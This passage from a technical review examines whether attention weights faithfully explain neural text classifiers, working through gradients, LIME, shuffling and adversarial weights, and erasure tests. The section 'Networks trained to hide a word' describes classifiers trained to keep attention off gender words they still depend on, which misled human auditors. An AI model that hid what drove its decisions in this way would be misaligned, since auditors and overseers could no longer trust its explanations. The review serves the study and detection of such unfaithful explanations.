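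This last score is closely related to the products in the table above. In a two-class network with one linear layer, the gradient with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $s_t$ times a factor that is the same at every position, so weight times gradient ranks positions by the size of $\alpha_t s_t$. Liu and colleagues also separated the sign of the gradient from its size. The table gives the share of violations on Yelp reviews and on news articles from the AG News collection.

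| Explanation score | Yelp | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% |

The sign and the size help for different reasons. In the worked example, adding the sign leaves position 1 on top but correctly marks it as evidence against the answer. Adding the size moves position 2 to the top, and its positive score is correct. When only the sign is added, some of the remaining violations may come from positions that favour the answer more weakly than the average, because removing them raises confidence.

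The 30.9% is an average over convolutional, recurrent and image models, so it is not an estimate for convolutional networks alone. The test also counts any rise in confidence as a violation, however small, so a violation doesn't necessarily mean that the explanation was badly misleading. Removing words can create unnatural inputs, so Liu and colleagues used three kinds of removal. In two transformers that answer questions about images, attention weights did hardly better than random scores (45.4% against 46.8%).

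Sun and Lu's analysis suggests why attention weights usually do better than chance in simpler networks. Before softmax, each position has a raw attention score $e_t$, and the logit changes with it at the rate

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial e_t} = \alpha_t (s_t - z) .$$

On a text labelled "positive", training adjusts the network to raise $z$. It therefore tends to raise the attention scores of positions whose class scores are above the current average and to lower the others. On a text labelled "negative", the reverse happens. Over many texts, words that occur mostly in one class should acquire both a large class score and a high attention score. Sun and Lu found this pattern on movie-review sentences in a network without an encoder, but it depended on the constant by which the network divides its attention scores. With a constant of 10, words typical of either class generally had higher attention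 scores than neutral words. With 100, words typical of positive reviews fell below the neutral ones, but test accuracy fell only from 82.2% to 81.2%, so a developer monitoring accuracy would hardly have noticed the change.

They also describe a very short text, "is this progress", in which all three words had negative attention scores. "Progress" received the largest weight only because its score was the least negative. They also tested recurrent encoders, but no convolutional ones.

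### Different weights, same logit

Many sets of weights lead to the same logit. With the class scores of the worked example, each of these gives −0.57, to two decimals:

| Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.60** | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.22 | **0.30** | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| 0.05 | 0.232 | **0.668** | 0.05 |
| 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.03 | **0.56** |

Any of the four positions can have the highest weight. However, position 2 has the only negative class score, so its weight must stay between about 0.22 and 0.39, while each of the other three weights can fall almost to zero.

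In general, a text with $T$ positions has $T$ weights. They must satisfy two equations, one that makes them sum to one and one that fixes the logit. Unless all the class scores are equal, this leaves a set of $T - 2$ dimensions. Since all the weights are above zero, they can move slightly in any of these directions without becoming negative. (If the probabilities of $C$ classes have to stay the same, the number is generally $T - C$.)

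Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved a stricter version for transformers, in which the whole averaged vector must stay the same, not just the logit. If the vector has $d_v$ numbers, the equivalent weightings form a set of at least $T - d_v - 1$ dimensions. The same reasoning applies to attention over a convolution. Jain and Wallace's convolutional encoder produced 256 numbers per position, so for a discharge summary with 2,000 positions, at least 1,743 dimensions of weightings give the same averaged vector, and 1,998 give the same two-class logit. For a review of 100 words, the averaged vector may determine the weights uniquely, but 98 dimensions of weightings still give the same logit.

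Researchers disagree about what this means for explanations. The alternative weightings exist mathematically, but the network computes its weights from the text and may be unable to produce them. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) accounts for this in its definition, counting an alternative only if the network's own scoring step could produce it. Later experiments searched for alternative weights in trained models. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, add that in text classification the existence of alternatives may be harmless, because a review can contain several passages that would each justify the verdict. That seems right for redundant texts, but it does not help with the worked example, where only one position supports the answer and three of the four weightings have their highest weight elsewhere.

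Another response is to choose one representative from each set of equivalent weightings. Brunner and colleagues subtract the part of the weights that cannot affect the output and call the rest effective attention, some of which may be negative. Naim and Asher modify the calculation so that the weights still sum to one. They claim to prove that the resulting weights are never negative, but with class scores of 0, 1 and 2 and weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, their projection gives about 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09. In the worked example it gives 0.24, 0.29, 0.24 and 0.23. Position 2 now has the largest weight, but the weights are almost equal, and the network did not use them to compute its answer.

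### What gradients and LIME recover

A more direct remedy is to show the products $\alpha_t s_t$. They have the right signs in the worked example, they add up exactly to the logit, and they need no extra run of the network. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) lends them some support by mathematically comparing attention with two post-hoc methods, which explain a network after training. It analyses a simplified transformer with one layer of self-attention, in which the words' own vectors determine the attention scores, followed by a linear layer. This model has no convolution or ReLU. It may have several heads (parallel sets of attention weights), but with one head its output is again $z = \sum_t \alpha_t s_t$.

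Their first theorem gives the gradient of the output with respect to the vector $\mathbf{x}_t$ of the word at position $t$. For one head it can be written

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_t} z = \alpha_t \left[ \mathbf{a} + (s_t - z)\, \mathbf{b} \right],$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are the same at every position in the text. The vector $\mathbf{a}$ reflects a word's effect on the content of the average, and $\mathbf{b}$ its effect on the attention scores. The factor $\alpha_t$ explains why gradient scores partly agree with attention weights, and the bracket explains why they don't agree fully. For attention over a convolution, the same calculation gives

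$$\nabla_{\mathbf{h}_t} z = \alpha_t \left[ \boldsymbol{\beta} + (s_t - z)\, \nabla_{\mathbf{h}_t} e_t \right],$$

which has the same form, except that the second vector may differ from one position to the next.

The second theorem concerns LIME, a method that replaces random subsets of the words with a placeholder, records the outputs, and fits a linear formula that predicts the output from the words that remain. Each word's coefficient is its score. For long texts without repeated words, Lopardo and colleagues show that the score of the word at position $t$ is approximately

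$$\tfrac{3}{2} \left( \alpha_t s_t - \alpha^{\circ}_t s^{\circ}_t \right),$$

where the circles mark the values for the placeholder at the same position. If the placeholder's class score is near zero, LIME therefore recovers the products up to a constant factor. If a word's class score is zero, its attention weight adds nothing to the LIME score, however large it is. The approximation also matched the output of the LIME software closely on real reviews with repeated words.

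Lopardo and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods capture more useful information than attention weights do. The theorems establish only what the two methods compute in this architecture and that both take the final layer into account. They do not prove that either method is faithful, and Lopardo and colleagues caution that the results may not extend directly to networks with several layers or with ReLU.

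One limit of the products at the level of positions comes from the constant term of the linear layer, which the decomposition set aside. Suppose that in the worked example every class score is 0.5 lower and the constant is 0.5 higher. This leaves the logit unchanged, whatever the weights, because they sum to one. But the product for position 1 changes from 0.12 to −0.18. The sign of a weak contribution can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of how to divide the logit between the positions and the constant. The sign of a strong contribution is less likely to change (position 2 goes from −0.75 to −0.875), and the effect of removing a position and rescaling the remaining weights stays the same.

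The products also treat the attention weights as given, so they show how the network combined the positions but not why position 1 received a weight of 0.60. As with max-pooling, the simple sum no longer holds if another layer with ReLU follows.

### From positions to words

The weights and products so far belong to n-grams, but readers of a heatmap look at words. With filters of width $k$, each position mixes $k$ words, and each word enters $k$ positions, except near the ends of the text. Serrano and Smith's convolutional encoder combines windows of three and five words, so each position draws on five words. Brunner and colleagues list a dozen papers on transformers and related models that present attention between vectors that mix several words as attention between the words themselves.

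A display that colours one word per n-gram could put the weight of 0.67 for "is not good" on any of the three words, depending on whether it uses the first, middle or last. The network's arithmetic shows which choice is right. For a single convolutional layer with ReLU or with no activation function, each class score splits by word in the same way as a filter's score:

$$s_t = \sum_{j:\, F_{tj} > 0} \beta_j \sum_{m=1}^{k} \langle \mathbf{w}_{t+m-1}, \mathbf{f}_j^{(m)} \rangle ,$$

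where $m$ is the slot in the filter. (Without ReLU, the outer sum runs over all filters.) A word's total is then the sum of its shares in all the positions it enters, each multiplied by that position's attention weight.

In the toy review, "not" contributes −0.37 through "film is not" and −2.00 through "is not good", which make up the whole logit of about −2.36. "Good" contributes exactly zero at this stage, because its effects on the two filters again cancel. A heatmap that colours the last word of each n-gram would still highlight "good" with a weight of 0.67.

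Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, removed words from texts and measured how often the decision changed, using networks with five kinds of encoder, one of them convolutional. With additive attention, removing the word with the highest weight changed 8.4% of decisions on average across the encoders, and removing the word with the highest weight times gradient changed 11.7%. With dot-product attention, the averages were 5.4% and 8.2%. Using the gradient therefore also helped identify influential words, but removing the top-ranked word left most decisions unchanged under either ranking.

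Splitting the class scores by word is not enough to predict the effect of changing a word. The raw attention scores are computed from the same mixed vectors, so changing one word can alter the raw scores at $k$ positions, and softmax then adjusts the weights at all the others.

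## Tests that swap the attention weights, and the replies to them

In principle, many weightings give the same logit. Jain and Wallace tested in 2019 whether this happens in trained networks. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of word importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. In most of their experiments, neither condition held.

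### Agreement with gradient and leave-one-out scores

For each text, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention weight and again by gradient score, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. This statistic looks at every pair of words. If the rankings put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D} .$$

A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. At 0.4 the rankings agree on 70% of the pairs. They then repeated the comparison with leave-one-out scores. The table gives the average tau for each predicted class in their seven classification datasets. The averaging encoder in the last column passes each word's vector through a small layer without information from other words.

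| Dataset | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (movie-review sentences) | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| IMDb (movie reviews) | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Tweets about drug reactions | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.29 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
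| Discharge summaries, diabetes | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Discharge summaries, type of anaemia | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.81 / 0.81 |

For the recurrent encoder, most correlations between attention weights and gradient scores are around 0.4, and on 20 Newsgroups there is almost no correlation. The averaging encoder's correlations are much higher, partly because of its structure. With the attention weights held fixed, a word in an averaging encoder affects the output only through its own position, so its gradient score is its attention weight multiplied by a factor that depends on the word itself. In a BiLSTM, a word can also affect the output through every other position, whatever weight its own position has.

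Tau has a weakness on long texts because it counts every pair of words equally. A discharge summary of 2,000 words has about two million pairs, and in nearly all of them both words matter very little. Attention and gradients could agree on the five most important words and still have a low tau. The table therefore shows that the full rankings differ, but not that a reader of the heatmap would look at the wrong words.

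### Shuffled and adversarial weights

For the second condition, Jain and Wallace ran the network on a text, kept the position vectors fixed, and randomly shuffled the attention weights among positions. They did this 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the output. In their plots, many texts have a very high attention weight but a very small change in output. For the negative review in which the word "waste" stood out, shuffling typically changed the predicted probability by 0.006.

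They also searched deliberately for the most different weights that leave the output almost unchanged. To measure the difference between the original weights $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ and the alternative $\tilde{\boldsymbol{\alpha}}$ they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\boldsymbol{\alpha}, \tilde{\boldsymbol{\alpha}}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\boldsymbol{\alpha} \,\|\, \mathbf{m}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde{\boldsymbol{\alpha}} \,\|\, \mathbf{m}), \qquad \mathbf{m} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\boldsymbol{\alpha} + \tilde{\boldsymbol{\alpha}}),$$

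where $\mathrm{KL}(\mathbf{p} \,\|\, \mathbf{q}) = \sum_t p_t \ln (p_t / q_t)$. It is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that do not overlap at all. (In the earlier worked example, the weighting that favours position 1 and the one that favours position 3 are 0.25 apart.) The search maximised this divergence while keeping the total variation distance between the two outputs within 0.01. For a large number of texts it came close to 0.69. A text with one dominant attention weight was only slightly harder to manipulate than the others.

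In the movie review, the adversarial weights highlight "was" instead of "waste", and the network still gives "positive" a probability of 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a heatmap that presents either one as the reason is misleading.

Discharge summaries that the network classified as diabetic were an exception. Shuffling their attention weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only alternative weights that were fairly similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are very reliable signs of diabetes, and that the prediction changes sharply if those words lose their attention. Summaries classified as not diabetic behaved like the other datasets. This makes sense, since no particular phrase establishes that a patient does not have diabetes, which leaves no specific words for attention to concentrate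 on.

The limit of 0.01 allows large changes in the logit when the network is confident. In the movie review, any probability between 0 and 0.02 counts as unchanged, so the logit may take any value below −3.9. If the original probability were 0.5, the logit would have to stay within 0.04 of its original value. Some of the adversarial weightings may therefore change the network's internal evidence considerably while keeping the output within the limit.

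### The missing figures for convolutional encoders

Jain and Wallace also trained convolutional encoders, but those results are in an online supplement of interactive plots, not in the printed tables. In the final version of the paper, they describe convolutional encoders as "somewhere between" the recurrent and averaging ones in design. In another version, their only comment on the correlations is that the results with convolutional encoders "are comparable" to those with the BiLSTM. If so, attention and gradients can diverge even when a network mixes information only within windows of seven words.

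The swapping experiments should partly carry over to convolutional classifiers. They leave the position vectors unchanged, so the same freedom to choose other weights exists after a convolution, but those weights may preserve the output for a different reason. In a BiLSTM, the vector at "was" may contain information about "waste", in which case moving the attention from one to the other changes little about what the final layer receives. A convolution with a seven-word window could not put that information there, because the two words are at least ten places apart in that review. An adversarial weighting would instead have to favor other n-grams whose class scores average to a similar logit. This is often possible in a long review, but it is a less damaging finding because those n-grams would carry evidence of their own.

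### Whether an explanation has to be the only one

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, call the correlation results convincing but dispute the swapping experiments. Their first objection is that attention weights depend on the rest of the network, because a trained component computes them from the position vectors, and its parameters were fitted together with the network's other parameters. Jain and Wallace bypassed that component and chose new weights by hand, separately for each text. They did not show that any setting of the component's parameters would produce the new weights for even one text, let alone for a whole dataset. The heatmap that highlights "was" therefore describes a calculation that no trained network is known to perform. People who display attention weights claim that the network learned to weight these words, and an experiment that removes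 the learned part cannot refute that claim.

The second objection is that an explanation need not be unique. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". An average IMDb review has 179 words and the model outputs a single number, so they are not surprised that other weightings can produce the same output. The existence of another weighting does not show that the model didn't use the original one.

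Both objections seem right, but the swapping experiments still refute a common reading of heatmaps, on which the network called the review negative because it attended to "waste" and would have answered differently if it had not. Swapping the weights did not change its answer for that review. It doesn't follow that "waste" contributed nothing to the actual calculation, or that "was" explains it equally well. The network gave its weight to "waste", and that position's contribution, $\alpha_t s_t$, went into the logit.

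The arithmetic of shuffling also shows why an unchanged output is hard to interpret. With class scores $s_t$ and their plain average $\bar{s}$, the logit under all possible shuffles has mean $\bar{s}$ and variance

$$\frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\alpha_t - \tfrac{1}{T}\right)^2 \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(s_t - \bar{s}\right)^2 .$$

Even with a dominant weight, shuffling does little if the class scores are nearly equal across positions. This may happen because the text repeats its message, which is the harmless case that Naim and Asher describe. The encoder may also have spread the same information over all positions, in which case the attention weights don't show which words mattered. The swapping experiments do not distinguish between the two cases.

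A large change under shuffling would not show that attention weights explain the decision either. In the earlier worked example, 10 of the 24 ways to distribute the four weights flip the decision to "positive", so the output depends strongly on the weights, yet the heatmap still highlights the wrong position. The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter establishes that non-unique weights may be explanatory, but other evidence is needed to determine whether they are.

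Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, take a middle position. They agree that a network whose output survives a change of weights is not necessarily at fault, but they count fragility in favour of interpretability, because it reduces the number of explanations compatible with the output. The worked example suggests that fragility is only weak evidence. They are more troubled by alternatives that put most of the weight on words with no apparent relevance to the task, and they trace the problem to the encoder. A classifier has no incentive to preserve each word's identity in the vector at its position, so a recurrent encoder is free to discard it. One of their remedies adds a penalty during training,

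$$\frac{\delta}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\| \mathbf{h}_t - \mathbf{e}_t \right\|^2 ,$$

which keeps the encoder's vector $\mathbf{h}_t$ close to the original word vector $\mathbf{e}_t$. They conclude that such constraints make attention more credible as an explanation of recurrent networks. However, they define a faithful weighting as one that concentrates on the words a human reader would judge relevant, and this comes closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

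### Four tests on learned weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed experiments to replace the ones they rejected. They used only recurrent encoders, arguing that Jain and Wallace drew firm conclusions only about those.

The simplest test is whether the network needs attention at all. Wiegreffe and Pinter froze the attention weights so that every position counted equally, trained the rest of the network, and compared F1 scores (a measure that combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right). The score fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. Attention can't explain much in a network that does almost as well without it, so they dropped both datasets as test cases. This weakens some of the evidence against attention as an explanation, including the very low correlations on 20 Newsgroups.

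Next they trained the same network eight times from different random starting values to measure how much its attention weights vary by chance. On SST the weights were surprisingly stable. On the diabetes data they varied a great deal for the negative class, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for that class are less remarkable. But this variation is also a problem for using attention as an explanation. If two equally good networks highlight different words in the same summary, a doctor who sees one heatmap learns about that network but perhaps not much about the summary.

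The third test imposed the attention weights from a trained recurrent network on a much simpler one, which processes each word without access to its neighbours. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help the simpler network. The table gives F1 scores. The first two rows are for the recurrent network itself, and the last row uses weights from the fourth test.

| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
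|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word by word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word, weights from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, weights from the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

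The borrowed weights worked better than the weights the simple network learned. The difference is large on the diabetes dataset (0.753 against 0.699), but on SST it is only 0.007, which is too small to mean much. So in ordinary training, the attention layer learns something about which words are informative.

The fourth test answers the objection that nobody had produced an adversarial network. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained one to copy the predictions of an existing network $b$ while moving its attention weights away from that network's. For each text the adversary $a$ minimises

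$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\boldsymbol{\alpha}_a \,\|\, \boldsymbol{\alpha}_b) ,$$

where TVD is the total variation distance between the outputs and $\lambda$ sets how much the difference in attention counts. With $\lambda$ at zero, the copy had no reason to avoid the original weights and ended up close to them, with an average divergence between 0.04 and 0.10 on the four datasets. With larger values, the adversaries reached divergences of 0.41 to 0.51 and matched the original F1 scores almost exactly.

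Wiegreffe and Pinter stress that this is well short of what Jain and Wallace found text by text. But in their full results, an adversary on IMDb reached a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, while its output differed from the original network's by only 0.022 on average. Its F1 score was 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. On diabetes, an adversary with a divergence of 0.646 had an F1 score of only 0.690, down from the original network's 0.775. Here, too, the diabetes network depended on its attention weights more than the movie-review network did.

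Wiegreffe and Pinter's main counterargument rests on the last row of the table, which shows that the adversary's weights were nearly useless to the word-by-word network except on anaemia. They attribute the good score there to the imbalance of the classes and to an adversary that stayed closer to the original. They take the row as evidence that normal weights capture information about the data that adversarial weights lack.

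The IMDb results can also be read less favourably. The adversary classified reviews as well as the original network, yet its highlighted words were less informative than an average of all the words (0.700 against 0.863). The recurrent encoder had most likely carried the information it needed from other words to the positions with high weights. A heatmap of that network would mislead readers about which words its decisions depended on. The third test measures whether the weights pick out informative words, but a network can also rely on words that its weights do not pick out.

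Tutek and Šnajder repeated the adversarial training and found it hard to draw conclusions from the results. An adversary that has to copy another network's predictions must also copy its mistakes, which pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and perhaps towards similar weights. This may be part of why distant weights are hard to find. Tutek and Šnajder add that a high divergence alone doesn't show whether the new weights are absurd or just another sensible choice.

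Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that anyone who wants only a plausible account of a decision can ignore the alternative weights, since such an account need not be unique. But they confirm that adversarial weights exist for some recurrent classifiers, and they concede that this should give pause to anyone who expects attention to provide one true, faithful interpretation.

### Networks trained to hide a word

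Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, share the objection to hand-picked weights. Since the model never produces those weights, they write, nobody would rely on them as explanations in the first place. Their own networks compute their attention weights in the normal way, but they were trained to keep the weights off chosen words, such as "he", "she" and "Ms.". If $m_t$ is 1 for a forbidden word and 0 for any other, the training objective gains the penalty

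$$-\lambda \log \Bigl( 1 - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t m_t \Bigr) ,$$

which grows without limit as the forbidden words take up all the attention. Unlike the adversary of Wiegreffe and Pinter, such a network has no reason to avoid sensible words that are not on the list.

One task was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians using short biographies. More than 80% of the surgeons in the data were men, and Pruthi and colleagues removed 90% of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons to make gender an even better predictor. A BiLSTM reached 96.4% accuracy with the gender words and 93.3% without them. The table shows the BiLSTM's results with a small penalty ($\lambda$ = 0.1) on this task and two others.

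| Task (forbidden words) | Accuracy without the words | Normal training: accuracy, attention on the words | With penalty: accuracy, attention on the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician (gender words) | 93.3% | 96.4%, 50.3% | 96.4%, 0.08% |
| Gender of a biography's subject (gender words) | 63.3% | 100%, 96.8% | 100%, below 0.000001% |
| Sentiment with an irrelevant sentence added (the whole review) | 49.1% | 76.9%, 77.7% | 60.6%, 0.04% |

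In the second task, gender pronouns alone determined the correct label. The network reached perfect accuracy with practically no attention on the pronouns, so it must have been using them anyway. The third task was the main failure, and Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the smaller networks lacked the capacity for it. BERT succeeded, with over 90% accuracy.

To find the mechanism, they also set the attention on the gender pronouns to exactly zero after training. The BiLSTM still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly, because the recurrent encoder had already passed the information to other positions. A network with no encoder, which applies attention directly to word vectors, fell to about 50% accuracy. Training had hidden this network's reliance on the pronouns differently, by making their vectors much longer, which kept the product $\alpha_t s_t$ large despite the small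 weight.

Pruthi and colleagues did not test a convolutional network, but such a network could use both mechanisms. With filters three words wide, the vectors next to "she" also contain "she", so the network could put its attention there. A display that colours one word per position would then colour the neighbours and leave the pronoun blank. Colouring the whole window would include the pronoun, whereas a display for a BiLSTM would have to colour the entire text to do the same. The second mechanism would need only a filter with a very high score for pronouns. Multiplying each weight by its class score, and splitting the result by word, should reveal both mechanisms.

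To test whether hiding a network's reliance on gender deceives people, Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students 50 biographies for each of three kinds of attention weights, with the attended words highlighted and the predicted occupation given. The students were asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said yes for 66% of the predictions with normal weights and for none with the weights that hid the reliance, although all the networks relied on gender. They also rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions. The normal weights received 3.00, the weights that hid the reliance 2.67, and the adversarial weights of Wiegreffe and Pinter, which often fell on a single uninformative word, 1.00. Three students are a very small sample, but they agreed almost perfectly, and the difference between 66% and zero is so large that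 a bigger sample is hardly necessary.

This result matters more for audits than for everyday use. An attention map with no weight on gender words is evidence that a network ignores gender only if the auditor also knows how the developer trained it. Networks trained without a penalty for attending to these words may never shift attention away from words they use, since nothing in ordinary training rewards it. The normally trained BiLSTM put half of its attention on the gender words it was using.

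### How recent work sums up the dispute

Researchers still cite these experiments, from 2019 and 2020, as two sides of an open question. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022; revised March 2026) describes the explanatory value of attention as debated. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls it contested and notes that most of the studies used encoder models for classification. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) concludes from the dispute that an attention layer is unlikely to explain anything if it can be replaced without loss, a point both sides could accept.

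Other recent papers favor one side. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes from the swapping experiments that several attention patterns can implement the same computation, so seeing one of them does not prove it was necessary. The conclusion about necessity is sound, but the claim about computation goes beyond the evidence, because Jain and Wallace imposed their patterns from outside. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper, reports a consensus that attention gives at least "an" explanation. This is Wiegreffe and Pinter's position, but the other summaries hardly support calling it a consensus. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts the laws relevant to a court case, also sides with Wiegreffe and Pinter, but it checks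 its attention weights by removing the highest-weighted sentences and observing whether the prediction changes.

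## Tests that erase attended positions, with and without convolution

Swapping attention weights changes many of them at once, so it cannot show which positions a decision depended on. Erasing chosen positions comes closer to showing this. Serrano and Smith ran erasure tests on 24 trained networks, eight of which had convolutional encoders. Their results are the most direct evidence on whether attention weights explain more after a convolution than after a recurrent encoder.

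### Networks and procedure

The networks classified questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics, IMDb reviews into ten ratings, and Amazon and Yelp reviews into five ratings. The average text length ranged from 73 words (Amazon) to 395 words (IMDb). Half of the networks were flat, with one attention layer over all the words. The others were hierarchical, with one attention layer that combined the words of each sentence into a sentence vector and a second that combined the sentence vectors. Serrano and Smith tested only the second layer of the hierarchical networks.

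Each design came in three versions. The first had a recurrent encoder that processed the whole sequence in both directions, the second had a convolutional encoder with filters three and five items wide, and the third had no encoder.

Serrano and Smith erased positions as in the earlier worked example, by zeroing a weight and rescaling the rest, and reran only the final classification layer. The encoder's vectors did not change, so the vectors at other positions kept any trace of the erased word. Serrano and Smith call this test a low bar because it checks only whether the weights rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, which may already differ a great deal from the words. A network could pass the test even if its heatmap misleads readers about the words.

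### Removing one position

Serrano and Smith first removed the position with the highest attention weight and, separately, another chosen at random. Removing the top position changed the output more in the vast majority of cases. In most of the exceptions, the two weights were almost equal. But even when the weights differed by as much as 0.4, the two removals often had nearly the same effect.

In the hierarchical recurrent networks, most decisions also stayed the same whether the top sentence or a random one was removed. Neither removal changed the predicted class for 84.2% to 89.6% of the texts, depending on the dataset. In the dataset with the most stable decisions, 8.7% of decisions flipped only when the top sentence was removed, and 1.3% flipped only when the random sentence was removed. Serrano and Smith found this stability surprising because these networks usually spread their attention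 over ten sentences or fewer, so a single sentence can hold a large share.

By the earlier formula, removing a position changes the logit little if the position's class score is close to the logit. Suppose a sentence has half of the attention and a class score of 3, and the logit is 2.5. Removing the sentence lowers the logit only to 2, even though the sentence had contributed 1.5 of the 2.5. The decision stays the same because the other sentences also support the same class. An unchanged decision is therefore weak evidence that the removed sentence did not contribute to it.

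### Removing positions until the decision flips

For this reason, Serrano and Smith also removed positions cumulatively, from the top of a ranking downwards, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. The ideal comparison would be with the smallest set of positions whose removal changes the predicted class, but the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the length of the text, so they compared attention with three other rankings: a random order, the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and that gradient multiplied by the weight.

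With a linear final layer, the gradient has a simple form. If $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$, $\mathbf{w}_k$ its row in the linear layer, and $c$ the predicted class, then

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial \alpha_t} = p_c \left( \mathbf{w}_c \cdot \mathbf{h}_t - \sum_k p_k\, \mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{h}_t \right).$$

The bracket measures how strongly the vector at position $t$ favours the predicted class over the others. The position's own attention weight is not a factor, so the gradient ranking orders positions by their content, regardless of how much attention they receive.

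In the earlier four-position example, removing position 2, which is first in the gradient ranking, is enough to flip the decision. Following the attention ranking, which starts with position 1, takes two removals.

The trained networks behaved similarly. In all 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient ranking flipped the decision after fewer removals than attention on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. In ten of them, it needed fewer removals than attention on more than half of all test texts. Ranking by the product of weight and gradient was often slightly better still. Attention beat the random order in many cases, so the weights carry some information about importance, but the gradient ranking, which ignores their size, usually did better.

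The gradient ranking also has a weakness, because it can put first a position that strongly favours the predicted class but has almost no attention. Removing such a position changes almost nothing. Accordingly, in 14 of the 24 networks, removing the position the gradient ranked first flipped fewer decisions than removing the position with the most attention. The gradient's advantage over attention thus came from texts where several positions had to be removed. In all 24 networks, removing the position ranked first by the product flipped more decisions than removing the one with the most attention.

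The comparison favours the gradient-based rankings in one respect. They are signed and measure influence on the predicted class, whereas an attention weight may be high because of strong evidence for a different class. Removing such evidence makes a flip less likely. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that importance could instead be defined as influence towards any class, and that their test would not capture this. But someone using a heatmap to find out why a network chose "negative" will normally take the highlighted passages as reasons for "negative", so the stricter definition fits how people use heatmaps.

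### The effect of context width

The flat recurrent networks changed their decisions only after a large share of positions had been removed. Softmax usually gives a few positions high weights and the rest very small ones, so the decision often stayed the same even after every position a heatmap would have highlighted was gone. Decisions flipped after a much smaller share of removals with convolutional encoders, and a smaller share still without an encoder. On Amazon reviews, even with the least efficient of the four rankings, only 12.4% of the texts needed more than half of their words removed before the decision flipped.

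Serrano and Smith attribute the difference to how far each encoder spreads a word's signal. A recurrent encoder can copy the signal of "terrible" into the vectors of many other words, so the classifier can still use it after the position of "terrible" is erased. In a convolutional encoder with filters at most five words wide, a word can affect at most five vectors. Erasing those five positions, little more than 1% of an average-length IMDb review, removes the word's signal entirely.

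A decision may also stay the same after erasure because the text repeats itself, as when a question about sport mentions sport in several sentences. But the three versions classified the same texts, so repetition alone cannot explain why the encoder made such a difference.

Tutek and Šnajder provide more direct evidence of the spreading. For recurrent networks, they computed the probability of the correct class with all the attention on a single position, and averaged this over positions and correctly classified texts. On AG News, with additive attention, the average was 0.887, so a typical position was enough for a fairly confident correct answer, even though the average includes words unrelated to the topic. The average was 0.811 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.625 on IMDb, where reviews are longer and more mixed. They did not do this calculation for convolutional networks.

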